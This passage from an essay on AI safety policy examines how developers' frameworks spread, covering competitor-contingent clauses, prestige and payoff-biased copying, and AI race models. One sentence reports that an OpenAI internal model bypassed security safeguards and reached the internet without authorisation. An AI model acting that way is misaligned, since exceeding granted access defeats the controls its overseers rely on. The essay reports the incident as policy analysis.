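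A herding company wants to know what others have found out about a safety measure, so more research would help it. A conditional cooperator may already be sure that the measure works and want to know only whether its competitors will do their part, so it needs a way to check on them.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several frameworks contain a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what other developers do. Anthropic has had one since 2023. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its responsible scaling policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without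 equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then press the United States government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reversed this arrangement and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The existing safeguards remain in place whatever competitors do.

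Two of the three scenarios in an appendix concern "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that matter to international security. In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

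"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary. "General upleveling" applies when even one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match that safeguard, but will not necessarily delay its models.

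All three scenarios remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026. The company has added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

The scenario in which Anthropic leads may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Version 3.0 tied that threshold to the definition of a highly capable model. But Anthropic based the finding on models it expects to build, and did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Clear evidence that no competitor is close behind would be even harder to obtain.

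A clause accompanying the April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026, the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

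Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's decisions that month were tied less directly to other companies' conduct. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a dangerous ability counted for less if people could already get it elsewhere. This test depended on what competitors had released rather than on how well they protected it.

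### Conformity or conditional cooperation?

Hardly any of these clauses is triggered by what most developers do, as a conformist clause would be. Anthropic promises to match strong safety measures only if all the relevant competitors have them, but it promises to match a better safeguard if just one competitor has it. OpenAI's clause also needs only one other developer, whereas a conformist would ignore a single company that departed from the majority. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest because it refers to adoption across the field, but its stated reason is that the safeguards do much less good if others leave them out.

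The clauses express conditional cooperation only if the benefit of a safeguard depends on what other developers do. Anthropic argues that it does, because if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convincing for some risks. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can try another, so the refusal is less useful if an equally able model will help.

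This argument is less convincing for risks that arise inside a company. A developer that stops its AI system from sabotaging the company's research removes a real danger, whether or not competitors guard against sabotage. Anthropic's policy does not follow this division neatly. Its firmest unconditional promise is to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons, even though their benefit depends heavily on what competitors do. Cost may explain this better than the logic of cooperation, because those protections already exist, while the security that Anthropic now only recommends to the industry would be expensive to build.

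A conditional cooperator must also be willing to act once its condition is met. Anthropic has promised to raise its safeguards, and even to delay models, if its competitors do enough, but OpenAI's clause provides only for a change in response to a competitor's weaker safeguards. OpenAI could still be a conditional cooperator, since a company can start by cooperating and stop when others don't, as Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed.

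However, the starting point matters a great deal. If two developers begin with strong safeguards and each drops them only if the other does, both can keep them indefinitely. If each instead waits for the other to go first, they may never adopt them, even though both would have kept their word. Anthropic's change of starting point moved it somewhat from the first approach towards the second.

The wording of a clause can't establish a company's motive, because a company that simply wanted to avoid the cost of a safeguard could write the same condition and never find the evidence strong enough. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". Its conduct is better evidence of its motive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off training its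 next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but neither waited for all its competitors to agree to slow down too. A strict conditional cooperator would have waited for that agreement, and a conformist would have waited until a majority had slowed down. These delays were temporary, though, and a company might accept a delay of a few months but not of a year.

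Anthropic's promise to match strong safety measures is a fairly clear case of conditional cooperation, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are probably weaker cases. The promise to match a single better safeguard is closer to copying something because it works and is affordable. Meta's test is a judgement about how much harm a model would add.

That leaves open how the clauses themselves spread. A developer could be copying if it added one because other frameworks had one, whatever its content. But there were few frameworks to copy when Anthropic wrote its first clause in 2023 and broadened it in 2024, so conformity is an unlikely explanation for the early examples. It may be a likelier explanation for clauses that developers add now.

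### Whether standards sink together

The main worry about competitor-contingent clauses is that each company that weakens its safeguards will give the next a justification for doing the same. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 10, 8 and 3 on some scale. The most careful developer can lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the least careful. The second can then do the same. The least careful developer would then have set the standard for everyone without persuading anyone that its standard was right.

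OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully is meant to prevent this, but small increases add up. If five developers in turn each add 2 per cent to the existing risk, total risk rises by more than 10 per cent, even though each can call its contribution minor. Williams and Freund see a related problem in Anthropic's earlier clause, which gave the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared.

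Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. They still prefer the revision to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. They welcome the promise to match better safeguards, which could raise standards, and encourage other companies to make the same promise.

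Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a single company can raise standards at others even without such a promise. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. If he is right, a practice could spread from one developer, which cannot happen through conformity. But he names no practice that spread this way and has an obvious interest in the claim.

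The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responds to the worry about sinking standards by arguing that fixed thresholds penalise careful developers. A developer that holds back a model because it reaches a fixed risk threshold loses customers to a competitor that ignores the threshold, and the public may be no safer if the competitor's model can do the same harm. This is a serious argument about misuse by outsiders, but it does not help much with sabotage or loss of control inside a company, because a competitor's carelessness does not make the developer's own model any less dangerous.

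The reply also assumes that developers can judge one another's safeguards accurately. A company that overestimates how careless its competitors are will lower its own standards for no reason, and those competitors may then lower theirs in response to a real decline. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes, but outsiders could not tell whether it had judged its competitor fairly unless it also published the comparison.

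## Prestige-biased transmission, or copying the respected

Learners with a prestige bias copy those who receive deference and attention from others, even if what they copy is still rare. Prestige might therefore explain how frontier safety frameworks began to spread when only Anthropic had one, which conformity cannot explain.

### Why people copy the respected

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, begin with the problem that skill is hard to judge. A young hunter would like to copy the best hunter in the village, but even a good one can come home with nothing for days when game is scarce and scattered. Older villagers have had years to tell skill from luck. They watch the hunter they consider best, help him without being asked and excuse him from some duties. Henrich and Gil-White argue that people give this deference in exchange for access, because those who please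 an expert get to spend more time learning from him. A newcomer can then save effort by copying whoever receives the most deference.

The newcomer still doesn't know which of the hunter's habits matter. His success may come from his bows, his tracking or how well he sleeps, so it can make sense to copy everything, even habits that turn out to be useless, such as carrying a magic charm. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field. They also wrote, somewhat inconsistently, that prestige can be limited to one field, so that someone admired for playing hockey gets no special deference from people who don't care about hockey. A developer that copied everything a respected competitor did might adopt the names of its risk levels along with its tests.

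Prestige is easy to confuse with success, which is a result such as the number of animals a hunter kills. It also differs from traits that suggest success, such as age, confidence and job title. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, contrast these traits with the way other learners treat a person, which is harder to fake. A chief executive can sound confident about safety whether or not the company's practices justify it, but cannot easily make outside researchers study the company's methods.

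People also defer to those they fear, but that is dominance rather than prestige. *The Big Man Mechanism* describes research on university sports teams in which a player's rank in dominance did not predict their rank in prestige. A small developer that runs a safety test because its cloud supplier insists on it is yielding to power. Size is also distinct from prestige, though it often brings power and visibility. Anthropic was far smaller than Google in 2023, so if Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example, size was not the reason.

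### Experiments with children and adults

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 children aged three and four a film in which two bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The children then saw each adult alone, choosing between objects, foods or drinks, and chose between the same options themselves. The odds that they would copy an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her.

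In a second experiment with 48 children, the bystanders watched one woman either using objects or eating and drinking. Children copied her about 69 per cent of the time when the test involved the same kind of activity, but only about 52 per cent, close to chance, when it involved the other. This counts against the idea that people copy everything a prestigious person does, as does a later experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, in which children aged two to seven copied pointless steps in opening a puzzle box just as often from an adult whom bystanders had ignored.

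Adults may be less careful. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, asked 113 students to design virtual arrowheads for a series of hunts. Students could copy any of five existing designs after seeing how many seconds other players had supposedly spent looking at each. The analysis left out the 27 per cent who did not believe the other players were real. Among the rest, each extra second of viewing time raised the odds of choosing a design by 2 to 5 per cent, although the effect was statistically clear for only two of the four designs tested against the fifth. In the last of three rounds, when students could also see hunting scores, they relied on the viewing times about as much as on the scores, even though the scores were accurate and the viewing times were random numbers.

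Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, got a more reassuring result from an online quiz with 269 participants, who could answer each question themselves or copy another player. In the second round, players who wanted to copy could look up how often others had been copied in the first. They clearly preferred this count to a meaningless player number if the first-round copying had been based on scores, but there was no strong evidence of a preference if it had been based on the meaningless numbers. When scores were available, players preferred those. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the arrowhead players behaved differently because they had spent two rounds getting used to the viewing times before any scores appeared.

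In the quiz, the three best players were all in groups where nobody could see scores, and the others copied them only two, three and five times. Prestige can lead learners to the best person to copy only if somebody can recognise who that is. Safety policies don't come with scores, so a developer's reputation for safety may rest on something else, such as how well it writes or how capable its AI models are.

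Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested whether a reputation carries over from one subject to another. In a similar quiz with 397 participants, players most preferred to copy someone whom others had often copied on the same topic, such as art history, then someone often copied overall, then someone with a reputation in a different topic. They preferred even a reputation in a different topic to a random number, but the group with nothing better to go on copied on only 7 per cent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 per cent in the other groups. By analogy, if no developer were known for safety, one famous for powerful models might influence its competitors' safety policies, though probably less than a developer known for safety would.

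### Respect and influence outside the laboratory

Jiménez and Mesoudi call the overall support for prestige bias mixed. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters received more respect but had no more influence over disputes at village meetings, where schooling and fluent Spanish mattered more. More than a thousand texts on leadership in 60 cultures linked prestige with skill but contained little sign that people preferred to copy the prestigious, perhaps because earlier anthropologists took little interest in who learned from whom. In another study, people liked quotations no better when researchers attributed them to Vincent van Gogh than to an invented "Winston Perkins". However, liking a quotation takes no expertise and being wrong has no consequences, so participants had little reason to rely on a famous name.

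*Follow the leader (or not)* found that Fortune 500 companies were more likely to imitate peers with charismatic chief executives and less likely to imitate peers with narcissistic ones. The imitated practices included social responsibility programmes, whose financial benefits are about as hard to establish as those of a safety policy. The effects were stronger in fast-changing industries and weaker when a company already had experience with the practice. In 2023, the AI industry was changing fast and developers had no experience with safety frameworks, so they should have been unusually open to this influence.

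The finding is only indirect evidence of prestige bias. Charisma is a trait of the executive rather than a measure of how much others defer to the company. Observers may also assume that a charismatic leader gets good results, in which case the imitation is closer to copying apparent success.

### Acts that back up words

A respected person can recommend something without believing in it. In 2009, Henrich proposed that people guard against this by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that someone would be unlikely to perform unless they held the belief they profess. *Explaining costly religious practices* repeats one of Henrich's examples, in which a person says that blue mushrooms are safe and then eats some. The person may eat them out of hunger, without trying to send a message. This distinguishes the idea from theories of costly signalling, which depend more on what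 an act communicates. The act can also be easy for a sincere believer, as long as someone who thought the mushrooms were poisonous would have a strong reason to avoid it.

*Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* notes that people are more likely to install solar panels if those who recommend them have their own. In a programme covering 58 American towns, organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than organisers who had not.

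A developer that delays a release because of safety concerns may be doing something similar. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer believes its new model is dangerous. Suppose also that a developer with this belief would delay 60 per cent of the time, and one without it would delay 20 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished software. After seeing a delay, the competitor should raise its estimate to 75 per cent. A published policy is much weaker evidence. If 95 per cent of developers with the belief and 80 per cent of those without it would publish one, the estimate rises only to 54 per cent.

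Restricting a release to selected customers is harder to interpret than delaying it. A company may restrict access because it fears misuse, but it may also want to ration scarce computing power or advertise the model as too powerful for the general public. The costly training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are better evidence that a developer believes in catastrophic risk. Even so, a company without that belief might also have stopped training to deal with a security failure like OpenAI's.

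Some displays involve spending money on safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in announcing the third version of its responsible scaling policy, says that in May 2025 it activated stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons when it could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. The protections included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Acting before the evidence was conclusive is a sign of sincerity, but Anthropic also says the costs were reasonable, which makes the display less impressive than a long delay would be. It adds that some other companies now use similar classifiers, but they may have been responding to the same risk rather than copying Anthropic.

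Even a convincing display may fail to spread the practice. Someone who sees another person eat blue mushrooms can benefit by eating them too. But a competitor that sees a developer delay a release may become convinced of the danger and still launch its own model, because the delay has left customers looking for an alternative. Credibility-enhancing displays should therefore work best for safeguards that a company can copy without giving up sales.

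### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies gain by strengthening their safeguards rather than weakening them. Competitors would feel pressure to match a leading developer's published policy, and standards would rise across the industry. Anthropic also hoped that such policies would become voluntary standards or shape later laws.

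Anthropic credits its published policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing fits that claim, but it would also fit if all three companies had responded to METR's proposal or to questions from governments. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in concluding that its policy was influential.

Prestige bias can explain how developers catch up with a respected leader's safeguards, but copying alone would not create a race to improve them further. If the leader's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and its competitors' rate 4, 5 and 6, perfect copying brings everyone to 10 and then stops. Standards rise beyond that only if some developer expects to gain from being ahead or has its own reasons to improve its safeguards.

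A company must also be able to take the next step alone. Anthropic found its existing protections feasible but concluded that the strictest ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic had also expected danger thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to support a strong case. The race may therefore have worked for publishing frameworks and for moderately expensive safeguards, but stalled where the risks were greatest.

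Anthropic's description of companies "incentivized to improve" fits competition better than prestige. A developer that copies out of prestige bias treats the respected company as a guide to good practice, so we should expect it to copy even methods that outsiders never see. A developer competing for staff should copy whatever recruits ask about, as in Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits. If large customers want evidence of safety before they buy, developers should copy the documents those customers read. Public pressure should produce practices that journalists and critics can check, and effort should fall when they lose interest.

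All these audiences can see published frameworks, so the spread of those frameworks cannot show whether companies adopted them because of prestige, competition or public pressure. Competition and public pressure seem at least as plausible as prestige, and neither requires companies to look up to one another. The spread of a private testing method would be more informative, particularly if a company adopted it after working with a developer it respected and never mentioned it to recruits or the press.

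### Whose esteem counts

Competing developers may not defer to one another at all. They want the same customers, and Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" hardly suggests admiration. Henrich and Gil-White's account, in which people defer in exchange for access to those they want to learn from, also fits developers badly. A company cannot get into a competitor's laboratory by showing deference, and it can read a published framework without showing any.

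Learners can have a prestige bias without personally admiring the person they copy. In Chudek and colleagues' experiments, children copied the woman bystanders had watched, even though they were no more likely to choose her as a playmate and only 12 of the 48 children in the second experiment correctly identified whom the bystanders had watched. A developer might likewise copy a competitor it dislikes because other people take that competitor seriously.

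A developer shows prestige bias when it uses other people's esteem to judge which company has the best methods. If it instead wants the same esteem for itself, it is competing for an audience and has no reason to copy anything the audience cannot see.

Outside researchers are probably the best judges of a framework's technical quality, so their esteem should be the most informative. But prestige can sway experts too. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which art experts liked portraits more when told the works belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while laypeople were hardly influenced. Recruits' esteem has more direct commercial value because a developer needs to hire them. But recruits also care about pay and about working on powerful models, so a popular employer may not be respected for its safety work.

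Officials can direct attention to a developer by holding up its policy as an example, much as the bystanders did by watching one woman. They can also threaten companies with regulation, but a company that gives in to a threat is responding to power rather than prestige. Published rankings such as the Future of Life Institute's index give developers something like a score. In the quiz, players preferred scores to popularity when they could see both, so a trusted ranking might weaken prestige bias. But such a ranking would measure reviewers' opinions of safety practices rather than harm prevented.

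### When a respected developer retreats

Prestige can spread the abandonment of a safety practice as easily as its adoption. Suppose eleven developers have copied a practice from a respected twelfth, which then drops it. In each round, each of the eleven has a 20 per cent chance of copying the leader and otherwise copies one of the eleven at random. The expected share of the eleven that still has the practice falls to 80 per cent after one round and 33 per cent after five. Conformity would instead favour keeping the practice, because most companies still have it when the leader drops it. Such cases are therefore a good opportunity to tell the two biases apart, provided the companies are not all responding to the same commercial pressure.

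The result also depends on why people respected the leader. If they admired its powerful models, it might lose little prestige by weakening its safety policy, and competitors could keep copying it. If they admired its caution, weakening the policy should damage its reputation, and learners should start to copy someone else. That change may take time. The Tsimane continued to respect good hunters after hunting had lost much of its importance, and a developer could similarly keep a reputation for caution that it no longer deserved.

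A retreat can also undo a credibility-enhancing display. If a company presented a promise to pause as proof that it took catastrophic risk seriously, dropping the promise gives competitors reason to doubt its sincerity. Anthropic attributes its 2026 revision to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. A competitor that accepts this explanation can conclude that Anthropic still believes the danger is real. But a company that no longer believed this could give the same explanation, so the explanation alone should not persuade a sceptic.

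Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt some safeguards that it does not promise to adopt alone. If Henrich is right about credibility-enhancing displays, competitors should be more willing to copy the safeguards Anthropic uses than the stronger ones it only recommends. Anthropic has promised to report regularly on the gap between the two and hopes that publicity will encourage governments to act. This plan relies on public pressure rather than on competitors following its example.

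## Payoff-biased transmission, or copying what appears to succeed

In payoff-biased transmission, a company copies the practices of companies that appear to do better. This works well only if visible results reliably indicate how well a practice works, and for safety practices they often don't.

### The payoff rule

Suppose each company compares itself with one other company every year and sometimes copies it if the other did better. The share of companies with a given practice then changes by

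Δp = β p(1 − p)(π₁ − π₀)

Here p is the share of companies that have the practice now, and Δp is the expected change in that share over one year. π₁ is the average payoff, such as profit, that observers see among companies with the practice, and π₀ is the average they see among companies without it. β measures how strongly companies respond to a one-unit difference in payoff. β(π₁ − π₀) replaces B in Henrich's formula.

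Payoff bias, unlike conformity, can favour a practice that only one company uses. If one of twelve developers earns 10 with a practice, the others earn 8 without it, and β is 0.1, the expected share of developers using it rises from 8.3 to 9.9 per cent in a year.

Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gives a reason to copy this way. He imagines a learner who sees one other person's action and payoff, remembers only the last round, and knows the range of possible payoffs but not which actions tend to pay. Among the rules that never lower this learner's expected payoff, Schlag found that the one that raises it most is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. His 1998 version reaches the same result for actions with uncertain payoffs. If everyone in a large population copies this way, the mix of actions changes approximately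 as the payoff rule predicts.

Schlag shows that copying anyone who did better, by whatever margin, can lower expected payoffs when luck affects payoffs, because the learner treats a tiny advantage like a huge one. He also found that learners do just as well on average without seeing anyone else's payoff if they reconsider their own action more often the further its payoff falls below the best possible, and then copy whomever they happen to observe. A developer disappointed with its own results might therefore adopt a competitor's safety policy without knowing how the policy affected the competitor.

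Schlag assumes that any two people are equally likely to observe each other. That is doubtful for AI developers, since small ones probably watch the leaders more closely than the leaders watch them.

Learners may also credit success to the wrong practice. *Model 4*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, starts with a population in which 1 per cent of people have a trait that raises their payoffs by a tenth. Most of these people also have a second trait, rare among everyone else, that has no effect. As others copy the people with high payoffs, both traits become nearly universal. A developer's revenue depends largely on how capable its models are, so the most profitable developer's safety framework, whether detailed or thin, may spread for reasons unrelated to its quality.

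### When the disaster has not happened yet

In a hypothetical group of twelve developers, six skip an expensive safeguard. Each of these six earns 10 a year but has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that costs it 2,000, so its average payoff is 10 − 20 = −10 a year. The other six keep the safeguard and each earn 8 a year, so the safeguard is worth 18 a year to them on average.

The chance that none of the six risk-takers has an accident in three years is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83 per cent. In that case everyone sees risky developers earning 10 and cautious ones earning 8. With β at 0.1, the share taking the risk grows from 50 to about 65 per cent over the three years. The additional risk-takers make the chance of avoiding an accident slightly lower than 83 per cent. If the number of risk-takers stayed at six, it would take more than eleven years for the chance of at least one accident to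 exceed 50 per cent.

If one accident occurs in the three years, the average payoff for taking the risk drops to about −101 a year. Observers therefore see either 10 or a figure far below the true average of −10.

Schlag's rule handles this case better. Yearly payoffs range from −1,990 to 10, so β can be at most 1/2,000 to keep the chance of copying from exceeding 100 per cent. At that value, a cautious company that sees a risky one earning 2 more has only a 0.1 per cent chance of copying it, while a company that has just had an accident will almost certainly copy a cautious one it observes. The expected share of risk-takers falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If companies instead copied anyone who did better, that share would rise from 50 to about 75 per cent in the first year, even allowing for accidents. But a company that follows Schlag's rule must know how bad the worst accident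 could be, and must almost ignore the yearly differences in profit that its managers and investors care about.

Payoff bias fails completely if an accident hurts everyone equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities and assumes that a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally.

Suppose the twelve developers split the 2,000 loss from an accident evenly. Each loses about 167, so the risk-takers are still ahead by 2. Since the payoff rule depends only on the difference in payoffs, the risky practice keeps spreading even after the accident. If a catastrophe destroyed the industry, no developers would remain to learn from it.

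### Experiments on copying success

Copy-trading websites show investors how well other people's portfolios have done and let them copy the trades automatically. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) recreated this arrangement in an experimental market. Participants took significantly more risk when they could see how successful others had been, and more still when they could copy them directly. Lucky risk-takers tend to fill the top of any ranking by profit, so people who copy from the top copy the risk too. This problem should be worse among AI developers, because investors see losses fairly often, while developers may go years without seeing a rare disaster.

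Denrell (2003) pointed out that failures also become harder to observe when failed firms close. Suppose 100 firms try a bold strategy, and half gain 20 while half lose 20 and close. Another 100 firms play safe and earn 5 each. The bold strategy earns nothing on average, but anyone who studies only the surviving firms will find that it earns 20.

Outsiders would notice if a leading AI developer closed, so the failures they don't see are more likely to be near misses inside companies. If there were twenty near misses for every accident, the six risk-takers in the example would have about 1.2 near misses a year between them. If developers shared these, they could learn within a year or two what might otherwise take them a decade. The security failure that led OpenAI to delay training in September 2026 gave its competitors some information of this kind.

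In experiments by McElreath and colleagues (2008), most participants seemed to use a hierarchical strategy that drew on both the average payoff of each option and the number of people choosing it. One such strategy is to compare payoffs first and follow the majority if they are tied. A developer that learned this way would often follow the majority, because the payoffs of two safety policies are hard to tell apart. That would fit Haunschild and Miner's finding that companies copied practices based on their outcomes only when those outcomes were highly salient.

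### Imitation in models of an AI race

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model payoff-biased copying in a game about AI development. Two developers race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs 1 per round. Unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but the developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers also earn a small income each round, which an unsafe developer forfeits if caught.

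The model has three strategies. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Conditionally safe developers begin safely and then repeat whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Now and then, a developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where d is how much better the other did and k is the strength of the response. Han and colleagues mostly set k at 0.1. A developer then copies one that earned 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, and one that earned 10 less with a probability of 27 per cent.

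A prize of 10,000 in a 100-round race is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins alone and 150 per round to a faster, unsafe one. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round, excluding the small income and costs of each round.

| Chance of disaster | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
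| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a 60 per cent risk, developers would earn 50 each if all were safe and 30 if all were unsafe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 60, so others copy it and the population moves towards being unsafe.

Let s be the speed of unsafe development. Developers are collectively better off being safe when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent if s is 1.5. Copying favours safety only above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. The second threshold comes from comparing each strategy's total earnings against both types of opponent. Safe development earns 50 + 0, and unsafe development earns (150 + 75) times the chance of avoiding disaster. Between 33 and 78 per cent, copying spreads unsafe development even though developers would be collectively better off being safe.

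Conditionally safe developers do not change these thresholds in a short race, because they lose ground in the first round and can no longer win by the time they respond. Han and colleagues found that the range in which imitation leads developers astray widens as the number of teams grows. This happens because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

In a race of a million rounds, the distant prize matters much less than the income from each round, and safe strategies usually prevail. Developers in such a race can even be too safe, forgoing risks that would raise their own average payoff. The model leaves out harm to the public, so it cannot show that society would gain from the extra risk.

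The comparison of payoffs also assumes that developers know the average payoffs, including the chance of disaster, which they probably don't. If they saw only races without a disaster, unsafe development would appear to earn 150 against a safe opponent and 75 against an unsafe one, whatever the true risk. Copying would then favour unsafe development even at a 90 per cent risk. The 78 per cent threshold is therefore optimistic for an industry that has not yet had a disaster.

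According to Han and colleagues, the short-race results hold even if competitors share the damage. This is likely because a safe developer racing an unsafe one was not going to win the prize, so it has almost nothing to lose. In long races, where the safe developer has an income to lose, sharing the damage makes unsafe development more attractive.

### Networks and human players

Han and colleagues assumed that every developer could race against and copy every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) instead placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks. Each developer raced its neighbours, added up its payoffs and sometimes copied a more successful neighbour.

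Arranging the developers on a grid, where each had four neighbours, barely changed the results. Unsafe development became much rarer in short races on networks where a few hubs had many links and most developers had few. Hubs earn more because they compete in more races, so their neighbours tend to copy them. An unsafe hub's payoffs fall when its neighbours copy it, while a safe hub benefits. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the improvement almost vanished, so it depended on hubs earning more in total.

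Making a few hubs permanently safe also reduced unsafe development elsewhere. In long races, one such hub in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone develop safely. This probably doesn't transfer well to a leading company setting an example, because nearly all of the dozen or so leading AI developers compete with one another. That is closer to the original model than to a network with a few hubs.

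*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a version of the race in pairs. Unsafe development moved a player ahead faster and paid more in every round, but it raised the chance that a winner would lose everything at the end. For a player who was unsafe throughout, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Over a race of average length, two players who were always safe would each earn 59, while two who were always unsafe would each average about 61, 27 or 7, respectively.

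Even so, participants often chose unsafe development at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at a 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, but found no significant difference, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analyses linked unsafe choices to the opponent's behaviour. If a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical significance of that result depended on whether the analysis included the player's first move.

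These players may have been reciprocating rather than copying success. But they could also see how much their opponent had earned, and unsafe choices visibly paid more until the final draw, so the experiment cannot separate the two motives.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population that learns by copying higher payoffs. They added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then repeats the opponent's last move. When players responded strongly to payoffs, always unsafe was the most common strategy at 10 per cent risk, the new strategy at 60 per cent, and conditionally safe at 90 per cent. But the model fitted the participants' choices best when k, the strength of that response, was only 0.01. At that value, a player copies someone earning 10 more with a probability of 52.5 per cent, which is close to chance. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that payoff-biased copying produced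 the choices.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found that they shared no strategy. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Companies that look ahead

Economists usually assume that companies anticipate the consequences of their actions instead of copying companies that recently did well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Once the more advanced firm passes a steadily rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are equally advanced, they both pause if they are not too far above the threshold and race if they are far above it.

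Such firms can stop before anything has gone wrong, which pure imitators would have no reason to do, but they still need to know what their competitors are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, each holds out, hoping the other will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

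Real developers probably use both foresight and copying of apparent success. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 came before any catastrophe, so the companies cannot have learned from one at a competitor. Foresight explains those decisions better, though OpenAI was also responding to a failure of its own. Payoff bias more plausibly explains routine choices, such as how many weeks to spend on testing, where managers can see that a competitor spent less and came to no harm.

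### Which payoffs developers can see

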